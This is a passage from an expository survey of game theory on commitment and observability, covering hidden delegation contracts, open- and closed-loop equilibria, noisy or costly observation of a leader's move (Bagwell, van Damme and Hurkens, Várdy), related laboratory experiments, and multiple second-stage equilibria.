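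Player 2 could secretly switch to the weak contract in this equilibrium but would gain nothing, because Player 1 makes the high offer, the delegate accepts it under either contract, and the fee is the same. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why this generalises. A hidden contract can make the agent do something the principal would regret, but only at points that play never reaches. Here, the tough delegate would refuse a low offer, but Player 1 never makes one. By contrast, in the delegation game with hidden bonuses, a manager with a bonus of 3 overproduces on the path itself, by 1.5 units against a rival output of 6, so the principal gains immediately by removing that distortion.

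Koçkesen and Ok's first theorem covers hidden contracts in finite games with perfect information and a single subgame-perfect outcome, where only the principal can hire. If hiring is cheap enough, the principal's possible payoffs, before the cost of hiring, are those of the original game's Nash equilibria in which the outsider plays optimally at every point and the principal gets at least the subgame-perfect payoff. In the Ohio State example, firm 2 threatened to flood the market unless firm 1 produced only 64. A manager with a hidden contract could make that threat credible in a version of the game with finitely many outputs and a unique subgame-perfect outcome.

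In a later extension, both players can hire. Any Nash equilibrium outcome is then possible if it gives each principal more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

The ultimatum game also has sequential equilibria in which player 2 hires nobody and accepts the low offer. These equilibria require player 1 to believe, on unexpectedly meeting a delegate, that the contract is weak with probability at least 1/5. Koçkesen and Ok find that belief unreasonable because a delegate with a weak contract does exactly what player 2 would have done, so player 2 would pay for a delegate only to use the tough contract. This is forward induction, the same reasoning Bob used to draw conclusions from Ann's decision to enter.

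To make the argument precise, they restrict beliefs after a surprise. If another sequential equilibrium would have reached the unexpected point, the surprised player must think and act there as in one such equilibrium. Their second theorem shows that, under this restriction and with cheap hiring, the principal always hires if one of the Nash equilibria described above gives a higher payoff than the subgame-perfect equilibrium, and never hires otherwise. When one firm chooses its output before the other, the leader therefore plays in person and the follower generally hires a manager, even under a hidden contract. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the same division with visible bonuses.

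The restriction treats a surprise as a deliberate choice rather than a mistake, which is more plausible when the surprise is hiring someone than when it is an action easily done by accident, such as pressing the wrong button. The experimental evidence is less favorable to it. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran a laboratory ultimatum game in which responders received a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract the proposer could not see. Proposers apparently thought a delegate more likely to accept a tough offer, a belief Koçkesen and Ok call unreasonable. Koçkesen and Ok reply that the experiment defined contracts differently from their model and did not give the player who delegated the option to play in person.

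### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

All these commitments work only if the contract stays in force. If player 1 makes the low offer and the delegate refuses it, player 2 and the tough delegate lose $1 between them, so both would rather cancel the contract and share the dollar. If they can do so at any time without cost, and both know what has happened, player 1 can count on it and makes the low offer. Hiring a delegate then does not commit player 2 to anything, whether or not outsiders can see the contract.

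Gerratana and Koçkesen consider the case where the principal cannot see the outsider's move. In their ultimatum game, the low offer gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and the high offer reverses these payoffs. The agent collects player 2's payoff from the game and pays player 2 a transfer of 2 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after refusing one. The agent refuses a low offer because accepting it would leave 1 − 2 = −1, while refusing leaves −0.5. The agent accepts a high offer because accepting it leaves 0.

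After a low offer, the agent would like to propose a milder contract. But player 2 cannot see the offer, assumes it was high, and rejects any contract that gives them less than 2. The agent cannot give player 2 that much out of a payoff of 1. The threat to refuse a low offer therefore still holds, and player 1 makes the high offer.

The same device fails in a similar game. Player 1 chooses B or S, and player 2 sees the choice and then chooses B or S. If both choose B, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If their choices differ, both get 0. Player 2 would like an agent who always chooses S, so the contract must make the agent owe 2 after choosing S and at least 3 after choosing B. If player 1 chooses B, the agent stands to lose 2 under this contract. The agent can instead offer player 2 a flat payment of 2.5. Player 2 accepts, since the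 original contract would yield only 2 whatever player 1 did, and the agent switches to B and loses only 1.5. Player 1 foresees this and chooses B.

In the coordination game, the agent gains enough from abandoning the threat to make an offer that player 2 finds attractive without knowing what player 1 did. In the ultimatum game, the agent's gain is too small to make such an offer.

### Open-loop and closed-loop equilibrium

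Researchers who study games with many stages call the contrast between fixed actions and response functions open-loop versus closed-loop. The state is the position of the game at each moment, such as the firms' current capacities or the speeds of several vehicles. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard cases by what players observe. In an open-loop equilibrium, every player sees only the initial state x₁, and the action at time t is a function of it, γₜ(x₁). In a feedback equilibrium, the usual form of closed-loop equilibrium, every player sees the current state xₜ and acts on a rule πₜ(xₜ).

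In the delegation game, the pair of bonuses is the state at the start of the second stage. The open-loop solution is the equilibrium with hidden bonuses, and the closed-loop solution is the one with visible bonuses.

An open-loop equilibrium does not adjust if the state changes, as *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) notes, while a feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect. The open-loop equilibrium is the right solution when players cannot see what the others have done, but not when they can. The description of the game must therefore specify what players can observe before anyone can say which equilibrium applies.

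According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), open-loop and feedback equilibria often differ greatly in games where players' interests are only partly opposed. Feedback equilibria are also generally much harder to compute, except in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so it is useful to know when the open-loop calculation gives the same answer. The paper shows that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a local feedback equilibrium (one that is secure against small deviations) is also a local open-loop equilibrium if it meets certain second-order conditions.

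Large numbers of players can have a similar effect. *Open-loop and closed-loop equilibria in dynamic games with many players* (1988) starts from the idea that if each player is small, the others' best reactions to a single deviation are negligible, and it examines when open-loop and closed-loop equilibria then roughly coincide. In the delegation game, the prices with visible and hidden bonuses converge as the number of firms grows. They are 8 and 10 with two firms, about 5.15 and 6.36 with ten, and about 5.00 and 5.15 with a hundred.

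Many real situations fall between the two standard cases. Janani and colleagues point out that at a given moment two players may both see each other, neither may see the other, or only one may see the other, which can happen in two ways. Owner 1's visible bonus combined with owner 2's hidden bonus is a one-sided case. The paper gives a procedure for solving games with any mixture of these relations when dynamics are linear and costs quadratic. The procedure links each player's decision problem at one moment to the later decisions that depend on it, then solves all the problems jointly. In the paper's example, three players observe one another in a circle. The method assumes that everybody knows from the start who will see what.

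### Moving first without being seen

In theory, a hidden earlier move is equivalent to a simultaneous one. If owner 1 writes a secret contract in the morning and owner 2 writes one in the afternoon, neither the order nor knowledge of it should matter. Experiments have tested whether people behave that way.

Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, trace this research to an experiment that Cooper and colleagues published in 1993. The players faced a coordination game like Ann and Bob's. When they chose simultaneously, their choices settled near the mixed equilibrium, in which both randomise and often fail to coordinate. When one player chose first and the other knew this but not the choice itself, they tended to coordinate on the first mover's preferred equilibrium.

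Colin Camerer suggested in 1997 that knowing somebody has already moved affects people much as seeing the move would. In 2004, Weber, Camerer and Knez turned this idea, called virtual observability, into a rule for selecting equilibria. The rule starts from the subgame-perfect equilibria that the game would have if earlier moves were visible. If one of them is also a Nash equilibrium of the actual game, the rule predicts that people will play it. If none is, it predicts that the order of moves will have no effect.

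When Ann moves first in the coordination game, the rule treats Bob as if he saw her choice and matched it. Ann would then choose B. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium of the actual game, so the rule selects it. The rule changes nothing in the hidden delegation game, because bonuses of 3 are not an equilibrium there once managers respond optimally to their own contracts.

Weber and colleagues found supporting evidence in "weak link" games, another kind of coordination game. In a 2005 experiment by Huck and Müller, players could burn money before a coordination game, as Bob could. In a control treatment, the amount to burn was zero, so the first mover only picked which of two equivalent coordination games to play. The pair still became significantly more likely to end up at the first mover's preferred equilibrium. Forward induction cannot explain this, since a costless choice between equivalent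 games reveals no intention.

All these games have several equilibria, so the order of moves may matter only because it helps players settle on one. Capra and colleagues asked whether order also matters when there is only one equilibrium. They compared the selection rule with a bolder hypothesis, which they call General Virtual Observability. Under this hypothesis, a first mover acts as if the second mover could see the move and respond to it, even if the result is not an equilibrium of the actual game.

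One of their games was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim compensation for identical damaged antiques, between 4 and 8 units in steps of 0.5. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus 1 unit for the traveller who made it and minus 1 unit for the other. Whenever both claim the same amount above 4, either could gain half a unit by claiming 0.5 less, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 4. But a first mover who expects the second mover to see and undercut their claim would claim 8, since that leaves 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, while a claim of 4 brings only 4. The hypothesis therefore predicts claims of 8 from first movers and 7.5 from second movers.

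The other game was a variant of the trust game. An investor chose how much of 4 units to invest, and a trustee chose how much to return. The exchange took place only if the return was large enough to match the investment. Otherwise, each player got 2 units. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose zero. An investor who moved first and expected the trustee to see the investment would invest everything, because the trustee's best response would be to match it. A trustee who moved first would still return nothing.

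The researchers ran 16 sessions with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California between September and November 2025. Each participant played four games once, without learning the results between games. Two were versions of the Traveler's Dilemma, one with simultaneous choices and one with sequential but unseen choices. The other two were versions of the trust game, one with the investor moving first and one with the trustee moving first.

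| Traveler's Dilemma | Average claim | Share claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choices | 5.94 | 26% |
| Sequential, first mover | 5.57 | 37% |
| Sequential, second mover | 6.14 | 15% |

First movers claimed less than second movers and chose the equilibrium claim more than twice as often. Neither theory predicted this, since the selection rule implied no difference and the bolder hypothesis implied higher claims from first movers. Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first leads people to think harder about the game. Similarly, in a 2016 hide-and-seek experiment by Penczynski, players used more sophisticated reasoning when they moved in sequence without seeing each other's moves than when they moved simultaneously.

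The differences between first and second movers are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.039 for the average claim and 0.009 for the equilibrium claim. The evidence for a difference from simultaneous play is weaker. The same people claimed 0.27 less on average as first movers than in the simultaneous game, but the p-value of 0.041 comes from a one-sided test in the direction opposite to the hypothesis. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

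In the trust game, order made no detectable difference. Investors put in 1.94 units on average when they moved first and 1.98 when they moved second. Average returns, measured on a scale from 0 to 8, were 5.52 with the investor first and 5.37 with the trustee first. Weber and colleagues had found something similar in ultimatum bargaining, where the order of moves had a small effect on responders and almost none on offers. They attributed this to concerns about fairness outweighing the effect of timing, which would fit the trust game too. But the comparison of each person's own choices in the two versions includes only the 60 participants who kept the same role, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

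## Parameters seen with error or at a cost

A rival's parameter is often only partly visible. A trade paper may misjudge the size of a competitor's new plant, or a firm may have to pay to learn a rival's contract. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

### How a small error removes the advantage

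Two firms, a leader and a follower, each choose between two outputs. For the leader, S is a large output and C is the output it would choose if both firms moved at once. For the follower, S is the best reply to S and C is the best reply to C. With the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so the outcome is (C, C). If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, it makes the same choice. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it chooses S and gets 1 more than when the firms choose simultaneously.

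Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, s or c, which is wrong 10% of the time whichever output the leader chose. Then the leader cannot choose S for certain in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would know this, treat a signal of c as an error, and play S after either signal. The leader could then get 6 by choosing C, so it would deviate.

If the leader chooses C for certain, the follower plays C after both signals, so switching to S would lower the leader's payoff from 4 to 3. Therefore (C, C) is the only equilibrium outcome without randomising.

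The follower's refusal to believe the signal follows from Bayes' rule. A follower who was 99% sure of S before seeing c would still be about 92% sure afterwards, and one who was completely sure would remain so after any signal. The result is the same however small the error, even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times. More generally, if the follower always has a single best reply, the pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes of the noisy game are those of the game with simultaneous moves.

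The strategic table shows where the break comes from. With signals that are wrong 10% of the time, the average payoffs are:

| | S after both signals | Follow the signal | Do the opposite | C after both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 4.8, 1.9 | 3.2, 1.1 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4.2, 3.9 | 5.8, 3.1 | 4, 4 |

When signals are exact and the leader chooses S, the follower gets 2 whether it follows the signal or always plays S. The leader's advantage depends on the follower following the signal. With noise, following the signal gives only 1.9, so the follower does better by always playing S.

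The same argument applies to the delegation game. Suppose bonuses are whole numbers from 0 to 7, and each manager reads the rival's bonus correctly 90% of the time and otherwise sees one of the seven other numbers at random. If owner 1's strategy is a single bonus, manager 2 knows it in equilibrium and produces the same output after every reading. Owner 1 then does best by setting a bonus of zero, just as when bonuses are secret. So if the owners do not randomise and the managers respond optimally to their own contracts, both bonuses are zero and each owner earns 25.

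### A leader who randomises

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on considering only pure strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium whose outcome is close to the one with exact observation. Each player who randomises in a mixed equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it uses, and the two players' indifference conditions are enough to find the equilibrium.

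If the leader chooses S with probability p, the probability that it chooses S and the follower sees c is 0.1p, and the probability that it chooses C and the follower sees c is 0.9(1 − p). The follower gains 1 by matching the leader's choice in either case, so after c it is indifferent when these two probabilities are equal, which happens at p = 0.9. After s, it is then about 99% sure that the leader chose S, so it plays S.

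Let x be the probability that the follower plays S after c. The leader gets 3 + 2(0.9 + 0.1x) from choosing S and 4 + 2(0.1 + 0.9x) from choosing C. These payoffs are equal when x = 0.375. The leader then earns 4.875, close to the 5 it would get if the follower saw its choice.

For any error rate ε below one quarter, the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε, the follower plays S after c with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε), and the leader earns 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). This payoff is about 4.99 with 1% noise and tends to 5 as the noise vanishes. Because the leader sometimes chooses C, the follower has reason to respond to c, and this partial response deters the leader from choosing C more often.

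In a second mixed equilibrium, close to (C, C), the leader chooses S with probability 0.1 and earns 4.125. The follower plays C after c and, after s, plays S with probability 0.625.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed all three equilibria of this game with Gambit, a software package for game theory. He then varied the accuracy of the signal and found that the equilibrium with a high probability of S exists when signals are right at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the leader earns 4.5 in both mixed equilibria. Between 25% and 75%, (C, C) is the only equilibrium. Below 25%, the mixed equilibria return, because a signal that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right.

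The near-Stackelberg equilibrium in this example reflects a more general result. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allow several leaders and followers and find that small noise may eliminate some pure subgame-perfect equilibria. But unless payoffs coincide in special ways, equilibria of the noisy game always approximate at least one subgame-perfect outcome.

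In *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring*, Bearman (2023) explains why their argument works. The game trees with and without noise look quite different, but their strategic tables are nearly the same, as comparing the table above with its noise-free version confirms. The index, a tool from topology, identifies groups of equilibria that cannot disappear when payoffs change slightly. The Stackelberg outcome belongs to such a group, so some equilibrium must remain near it, though not necessarily in pure strategies.

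### Which equilibrium to expect

The game now has three equilibria, and the leader's advantage depends on which one the players reach. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two theories of equilibrium selection by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and found that the combined theory selects the mixed equilibrium near (S, S).

A different argument for the equilibrium (C, C) is that it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by switching to any other strategy. In the mixed equilibria, the leader is indifferent between S and C and has no reason to choose them in exactly the required proportions. However, the follower would lose only 4 − 3.9 = 0.1 by following the signal instead of always playing C, and this loss shrinks in proportion to the noise.

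Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where play ends up when large groups of players gradually adjust their strategies. Their game differs from the one here only by constants that don't affect incentives. In a broad class of adjustment processes in which better strategies become more common, play that starts near (C, C) converges to it, and the set of starting points from which this happens does not vanish as the noise goes to zero. Under the best-known of these processes, the replicator dynamic, play that starts near the favourable mixed equilibrium can circle it forever.

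Oechssler and Schlag also considered finite groups whose members occasionally switch strategies at random. When such switches are rare, a group with more than 1/ε members (more than 10 with 10% noise, more than 100 with 1%) spends almost all its time at (C, C). The only process that always led to the leader's preferred outcome was one in which players continuously move towards a best reply to the current state of the whole population. Oechssler and Schlag considered its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

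People behaved differently in a laboratory. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran the game at Humboldt University in Berlin with money payoffs that created the same incentives. Three groups of 40 economics students played five rounds each. The signals were always correct for one group, wrong 1% of the time for another and wrong 10% of the time for the third. Another 22 people played ten rounds with signals that were wrong 10% of the time. Everyone kept the same role and never played the same opponent twice.

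In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal was right. The experimenters wrote the signal on the outside and sealed the envelope. The follower wrote down a decision before opening the envelope.

| Signal wrong | Rounds | Both chose S | Both chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 69% | 22% |
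| 1% | 5 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% | 24% |

First-round choices gave Bagwell's prediction some support when the noise was easy to notice. With 10% noise, 13 of 20 leaders began with C, compared with 5 of 20 when followers saw their choices exactly. But the leaders then learned to choose S. In the last round, 19 of 20 did so with 1% noise and 9 of 11 in the ten-round session, not far from the 99% and 90% that the mixed equilibrium predicts. In the game without noise, some leaders moved away from S in later rounds, and Huck and Müller suspected they were bored.

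Leaders gained by choosing S because followers believed the signals. Followers who saw s played C only 16 times in all the noisy sessions, about 8% of cases, although the pure equilibrium requires C every time. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players keep the first-mover advantage and that play may have converged to the mixed equilibrium.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. With 10% noise, followers in the mixed equilibrium play S after 37.5% of c signals. In the round-by-round results, followers did so after 10 of 84 c signals, or 12%. Huck and Müller's own test covers only the last rounds, where too few followers saw c for it to detect a difference. The followers seem to have treated the signal as accurate, which alone makes S the better choice for the leader, with an expected payoff of 4.8 against 4.2 for C.

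This was also sensible for followers. When signals are wrong 10% of the time, a follower should believe the signal c as long as leaders choose S less than 90% of the time. In the ten-round session, two of the 11 leaders almost always chose C because they found it less risky, so c was more often right than wrong. Huck and Müller caution that with more than two outputs, play might settle between the two predictions.

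### Why no signal is off the path

In the noisy game, the follower sees each of the signals s and c with positive probability whatever the leader does, so neither signal is off the path. Nash equilibrium already requires the follower to respond optimally to both, given beliefs that follow from Bayes' rule. Subgame perfection adds nothing, since the only subgame is the whole game. Sequential equilibrium adds nothing for the follower either, because it restricts beliefs beyond Bayes' rule only at points that play does not reach. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) write in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* that it has "no bite whatsoever" in this version of Bagwell's game.

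When the follower observes the leader's choice exactly, subgame perfection rules out the follower's strategy of always playing C as an empty threat, because the follower would do better playing S on the off-path branch where the leader has chosen S. With noise, the same strategy is optimal after both signals if the follower expects the leader to choose C, since the follower then treats the signal s as an error.

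Jeong-Yoo Kim, an economist at Kyung Hee University, objects that this relies too heavily on Bayes' rule when signals are rare. He proposes requiring beliefs to follow the rule only if the signal's probability under the equilibrium strategies is above some threshold, citing evidence that people depart further from the rule for rare events.

Suppose signals are wrong 1% of the time, the leader is expected to choose S, and the threshold is 2%. A signal of c then has a probability of 1%, which is below the threshold, so the follower may take it to mean that the leader chose C. If the follower follows the signal, the leader gets 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C. This restores the leader's advantage without any randomising. However, the follower's belief after c is wrong every time c occurs, and a follower with enough experience would notice this.

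### Uncertainty about the leader

The follower ignores signals in the pure equilibrium because it has nothing to learn from them. It can learn from them if the leader's choice is uncertain for non-strategic reasons.

Suppose 15% of leaders always choose C, perhaps because they find it safer, and signals are still wrong 10% of the time. Even if all other leaders choose S, a signal of c is more likely to be right than wrong, because 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 is greater than 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085. The follower therefore trusts the signal, and an ordinary leader gets 4.8 from S and 4.2 from C, so there is an equilibrium in which ordinary leaders choose S for certain. But (C, C) is also still an equilibrium, since if all the ordinary leaders chose C, nobody would choose S and the follower would still dismiss s as an error.

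If 15% of leaders always choose S, that equilibrium disappears. The follower then believes the signal s even when all the ordinary leaders choose C, so each ordinary leader would gain by switching to S. If both kinds of stubborn leader are present at 15%, the only equilibrium is one in which ordinary leaders choose S. Each result requires stubborn leaders to be more common than wrong signals.

Errors in carrying out a choice restore the value of commitment, a result that Oechssler and Schlag attribute to a 1996 paper by Brigitte Adolph. If the leader intends one output but produces the other 15% of the time, either signal is believable whatever the leader intends, so the follower acts on the signal. The leader then earns 4.71 on average by intending S and 4.29 by intending C.

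In markets, a more common source of uncertainty is the leader's private information, such as its costs. A firm with low costs produces more, so the follower cannot be sure of the leader's output even if it knows the leader's strategy. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, reconsiders Bagwell's problem with such a leader and examines how the value of commitment depends on both the noise and the follower's uncertainty about the leader. The stubborn leaders above are the extreme case of private information, because their choice does not depend on the follower.

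### Errors of limited size

Bagwell assumed that the follower can receive any signal after any choice. But many real errors have limits. An estimate of a rival's output might be wrong by a few percent but not by half. Maggi also studied a version without private information in which firms choose any output from a range and the signal always falls within a band around the true output. The probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the edges of the band.

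The pure-strategy result still holds there. Greinecker and colleagues restate Maggi's finding that in every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, both firms produce what they would if they moved at the same time. The duopoly from the delegation example, without managers, shows why. If the follower sees the leader's output exactly, the leader produces 7.5, the follower produces 3.75, and the leader earns 28.125. When both firms move at once, each produces 5 and earns 25.

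Suppose the signal is never more than 0.1 away from the true output, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. If the leader's equilibrium output were 7.5, the follower would produce 3.75 after every signal between 7.4 and 7.6. If the follower produces 3.75, the leader gains about 0.0037 by cutting its output by 0.001. The signal then falls outside the expected range only once in 20,000 times. Even if the follower reacted to such a signal by driving the price to zero, the leader's average loss would be about 0.0033. Smaller cuts make the gain even larger relative to the loss, so 7.5 cannot be an equilibrium output. The same reasoning excludes every output except 5.

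But limited errors put some signals off the path again. If everyone expects the leader to produce 5 and errors never exceed 0.1, a follower who sees a signal of 7.5 knows that the leader has deviated and produced between 7.4 and 7.6. The Nash condition does not restrict the follower's response to such a signal, and the pure equilibrium depends on a response that would hurt the follower as well as the leader.

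Requiring the follower to respond optimally to every possible signal changes the answer. If the leader produces 7.5, the signal lies between 7.4 and 7.6, so the follower believes that the leader's output is between 7.3 and 7.7. Its best reply is then at most 3.85, and the leader earns at least 7.5 × 3.65 = 27.375. Since the leader can secure this amount whatever the follower expected, it must earn at least that in equilibrium. By the same calculation, if the largest possible error is h, the leader earns at least 28.125 − 7.5h, which is more than 25 whenever h is below about 0.42.

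Greinecker and colleagues prove in general that if the band of possible signals is narrow enough, the leader's payoff in every sequential equilibrium is almost as high as with exact observation. They first had to define sequential equilibrium for such games, because Kreps and Wilson's definition uses strategies that give every action positive probability, which is impossible when a firm can choose any output from a range. They instead use strategies under which every set of signals that matters for the players' decisions occurs with positive probability, and require nearly optimal play after each such set.

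They also prove that a sequential equilibrium exists in this class of games. With a narrow band, at least one firm must randomise in such an equilibrium, because the pure equilibrium gives the leader only 25 in the duopoly and the leader can secure more. The leader's advantage therefore survives small errors if large errors are impossible and the follower responds optimally to unexpected signals. If every signal can follow every output, the second condition adds no restriction, and the advantage depends on which equilibrium the players choose.

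### Paying to look

In *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004), the follower can observe the leader's action without error but has to pay to do so.

A follower who knows that the leader chooses S has no reason to incur the cost of observing that choice. The leader can therefore switch to C without being noticed, so the only pure equilibrium outcome in the game above is (C, C), however small the cost.

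If the leader randomises, looking has some value. Suppose looking costs 0.05 and the leader chooses S with probability 0.95. A follower who does not look plays S and loses 1 in the 5% of cases where the leader chose C. The expected loss is 0.05, so the follower is indifferent between looking and not looking. Suppose it looks half the time. The leader then gets 5 from choosing S, because the follower plays S whether or not it looks. Choosing C gives the leader 4 when the follower looks and 6 when it does not, which also averages 5. This is an equilibrium in which the leader keeps its whole advantage, whereas with noise it kept only part.

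This equilibrium depends on the leader being willing to randomise, and in many markets it is not. In the duopoly, let the follower look with probability λ and otherwise produce q₂. The leader's average profit from an output of q₁ is

λq₁(15 − q₁)/2 + (1 − λ)q₁(15 − q₁ − q₂).

Both terms are downward-opening parabolas, and so is their sum, so the leader has exactly one best output for any λ. The follower can work out this output without looking, so it does not pay to look. Its output then no longer depends on the leader's, and both firms produce 5. A cost of one cent is therefore enough to reduce the leader's profit from 28.125 to 25.

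Morgan and Várdy (2013) show that in many standard games, including competition in outputs and price competition between firms with similar goods, a small cost of observation gives the same equilibrium payoffs as complete secrecy. The result extends to indirect commitments of the kind Bulow and colleagues described, such as the one in the delegation game. If only owner 1 can set a bonus and manager 2 must pay to see it, owner 1's profit again has a single peak for any probability that manager 2 looks. Manager 2 can therefore predict the bonus and does not pay to see it, so owner 1 sets it at zero instead of 3.75.

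Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a different result for contests in which the second mover can buy a signal of the first mover's action and choose how precise it is. These contests have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment, and the first mover always earns higher profits in it than in the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ordinary contest.

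A cost of looking also affects how much off-path beliefs matter. In a signalling game, a sender who knows its own type chooses a message, and a receiver responds to it. In some equilibria every type sends the same message, and these equilibria depend on what the receiver would believe after a different one. Bearman starts from Tommaso Denti's argument that if reading the message has a cost, a receiver who expects the same message from every type does not read it, so its beliefs after other messages make no difference. Bearman proves that if such an equilibrium has a non-zero index, then when the cost is small enough there is another equilibrium close to it, in which the sender occasionally sends a different message and the receiver sometimes reads the message.

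In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested the costly version in the laboratory. In their 2013 article, they found that the value of commitment returns under quantal-response equilibrium, where players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

In the duopoly, if the leader's output has variance v, a follower who looks at it before choosing earns v/4 more on average than one who does not. If the standard deviation is one unit, looking is worth 0.25, so the follower would pay one cent to do it. The leader's output then influences the follower's again, so the leader has a reason to produce more than 5.

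## Second stages with several equilibria or none

With noisy signals, the leader's advantage depended on which of several equilibria the players reached. The same problem can arise in a two-stage game where everyone observes the parameters perfectly. Subgame perfection requires an equilibrium after every combination of parameters. The delegation game has exactly one after each combination, but in other games some second stages have several equilibria and others have none.

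### Several equilibria after the same choice

Player 1 publicly chooses X or Y. X ends the game and gives both players 3. After Y, the two players simultaneously choose A or B:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both would choose A after Y, then player 1 gets 5 from Y and picks it. If both would choose B, then player 1 gets only 1 from Y and picks X. Both strategy profiles are subgame-perfect equilibria, because (A, A) and (B, B) are both Nash equilibria of the game after Y.

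In the equilibrium with X, the threat is that both players will choose B, which would hurt them both. The incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game fails because the incumbent would gain by dropping it unilaterally. Here a player who expects the other to choose B gets 1 from B and 0 from A, so neither gains by dropping B unless the other does too. Forward induction would favour A, but subgame perfection does not require it.

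The definition also does not require the players to behave alike in subgames that are alike. Suppose that X is not available, and that player 1 can publicly burn any sum of money before the same coordination game. The players might choose A if player 1 has burned exactly 4, and B after any other sum. Burning 4 then leaves player 1 with 5 − 4 = 1, and burning nothing also leaves 1, so there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 1 burns 4 with no net gain. The same construction works for any smaller sum. Anyone solving a two-stage game of this kind has to specify which second-stage equilibrium follows each parameter, and the answer may be no better justified than that choice.

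### Players who restrict their own actions

Many commitments rule out some actions without settling on one. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, mention a firm that limits its capacity, a general who burns the bridge behind the army, and a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. In their model, two players simultaneously and publicly each restrict themselves to an interval of actions, then choose an action from it. The intervals are the parameters. Because intervals have no gaps and each player's payoff has a single peak, the second stage has a pure-strategy equilibrium for every pair of intervals.

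Suppose the firms in the delegation example have no managers, but firm 1 binds itself to produce at least 6 and firm 2 at least 4.5. They then produce exactly 6 and 4.5, and earn 27 and 20.25. Firm 1 would like to be a Stackelberg leader, producing 7.5 and having firm 2 cut back to 3.75. But because firm 2 can't go below 4.5, producing 7.5 would earn firm 1 only 7.5 × 3 = 22.5.

Firm 2's restriction does not reduce its profit on the path, because 4.5 is its best reply to 6. The restriction matters only if firm 1 produces more than 6. With other minimum outputs, the same construction supports every output for firm 1 between 5 and 7.5, and firm 2 gives its best reply in each case. Each pair of restrictions in this duopoly leads to a single second-stage equilibrium, so the wide range of outcomes comes entirely from the first stage.

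Bade and colleagues prove that players can always bring about the Nash equilibria of the original game and its leader-follower outcomes. Checking whether they can bring about any other outcome requires examining only four pairs of restrictions. Further rounds of commitment do not change the set of outcomes players can bring about. These outcomes are almost always inefficient, meaning some other pair of actions would be better for both players. Bade and colleagues interpret the set as a list of agreements that two parties could keep without an enforcer, and apply it to tax treaties, where two countries that each limit their range of tax rates can soften a race to the bottom.

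In *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024), only the leader restricts itself, and it must choose its restriction from a fixed menu. The leader can then end up worse off than if it had no power to commit, because players would play a bad equilibrium after the option it does not choose.

In the paper's first example of this, two firms sell at a price of 4 minus total output, and producing q units costs 3q − 0.4q², so each extra unit is cheaper to make than the last. If both choose their outputs freely and at the same time, each produces 5/11, or about 0.455, and earns about 0.124. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot. The leader's menu has two sets:

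- outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3
- all other outputs, meaning those up to 1/8 and those above 1/3

If the leader takes the first set, it produces 1/3, the follower produces 5/9, and the leader earns about 0.081. The second set allows the Cournot outcome but also a worse equilibrium. If the follower expects the leader to produce 1/8, it produces about 0.73. The leader's best reply to that would be about 0.226, which lies in the gap. Of the nearest outputs it may choose, 1/8 earns 0.0245 and just over 1/3 earns 0.0236, so the leader does produce 1/8. If the players would play this equilibrium after the second set, the leader takes the first set and earns about a third less than in the Cournot outcome.

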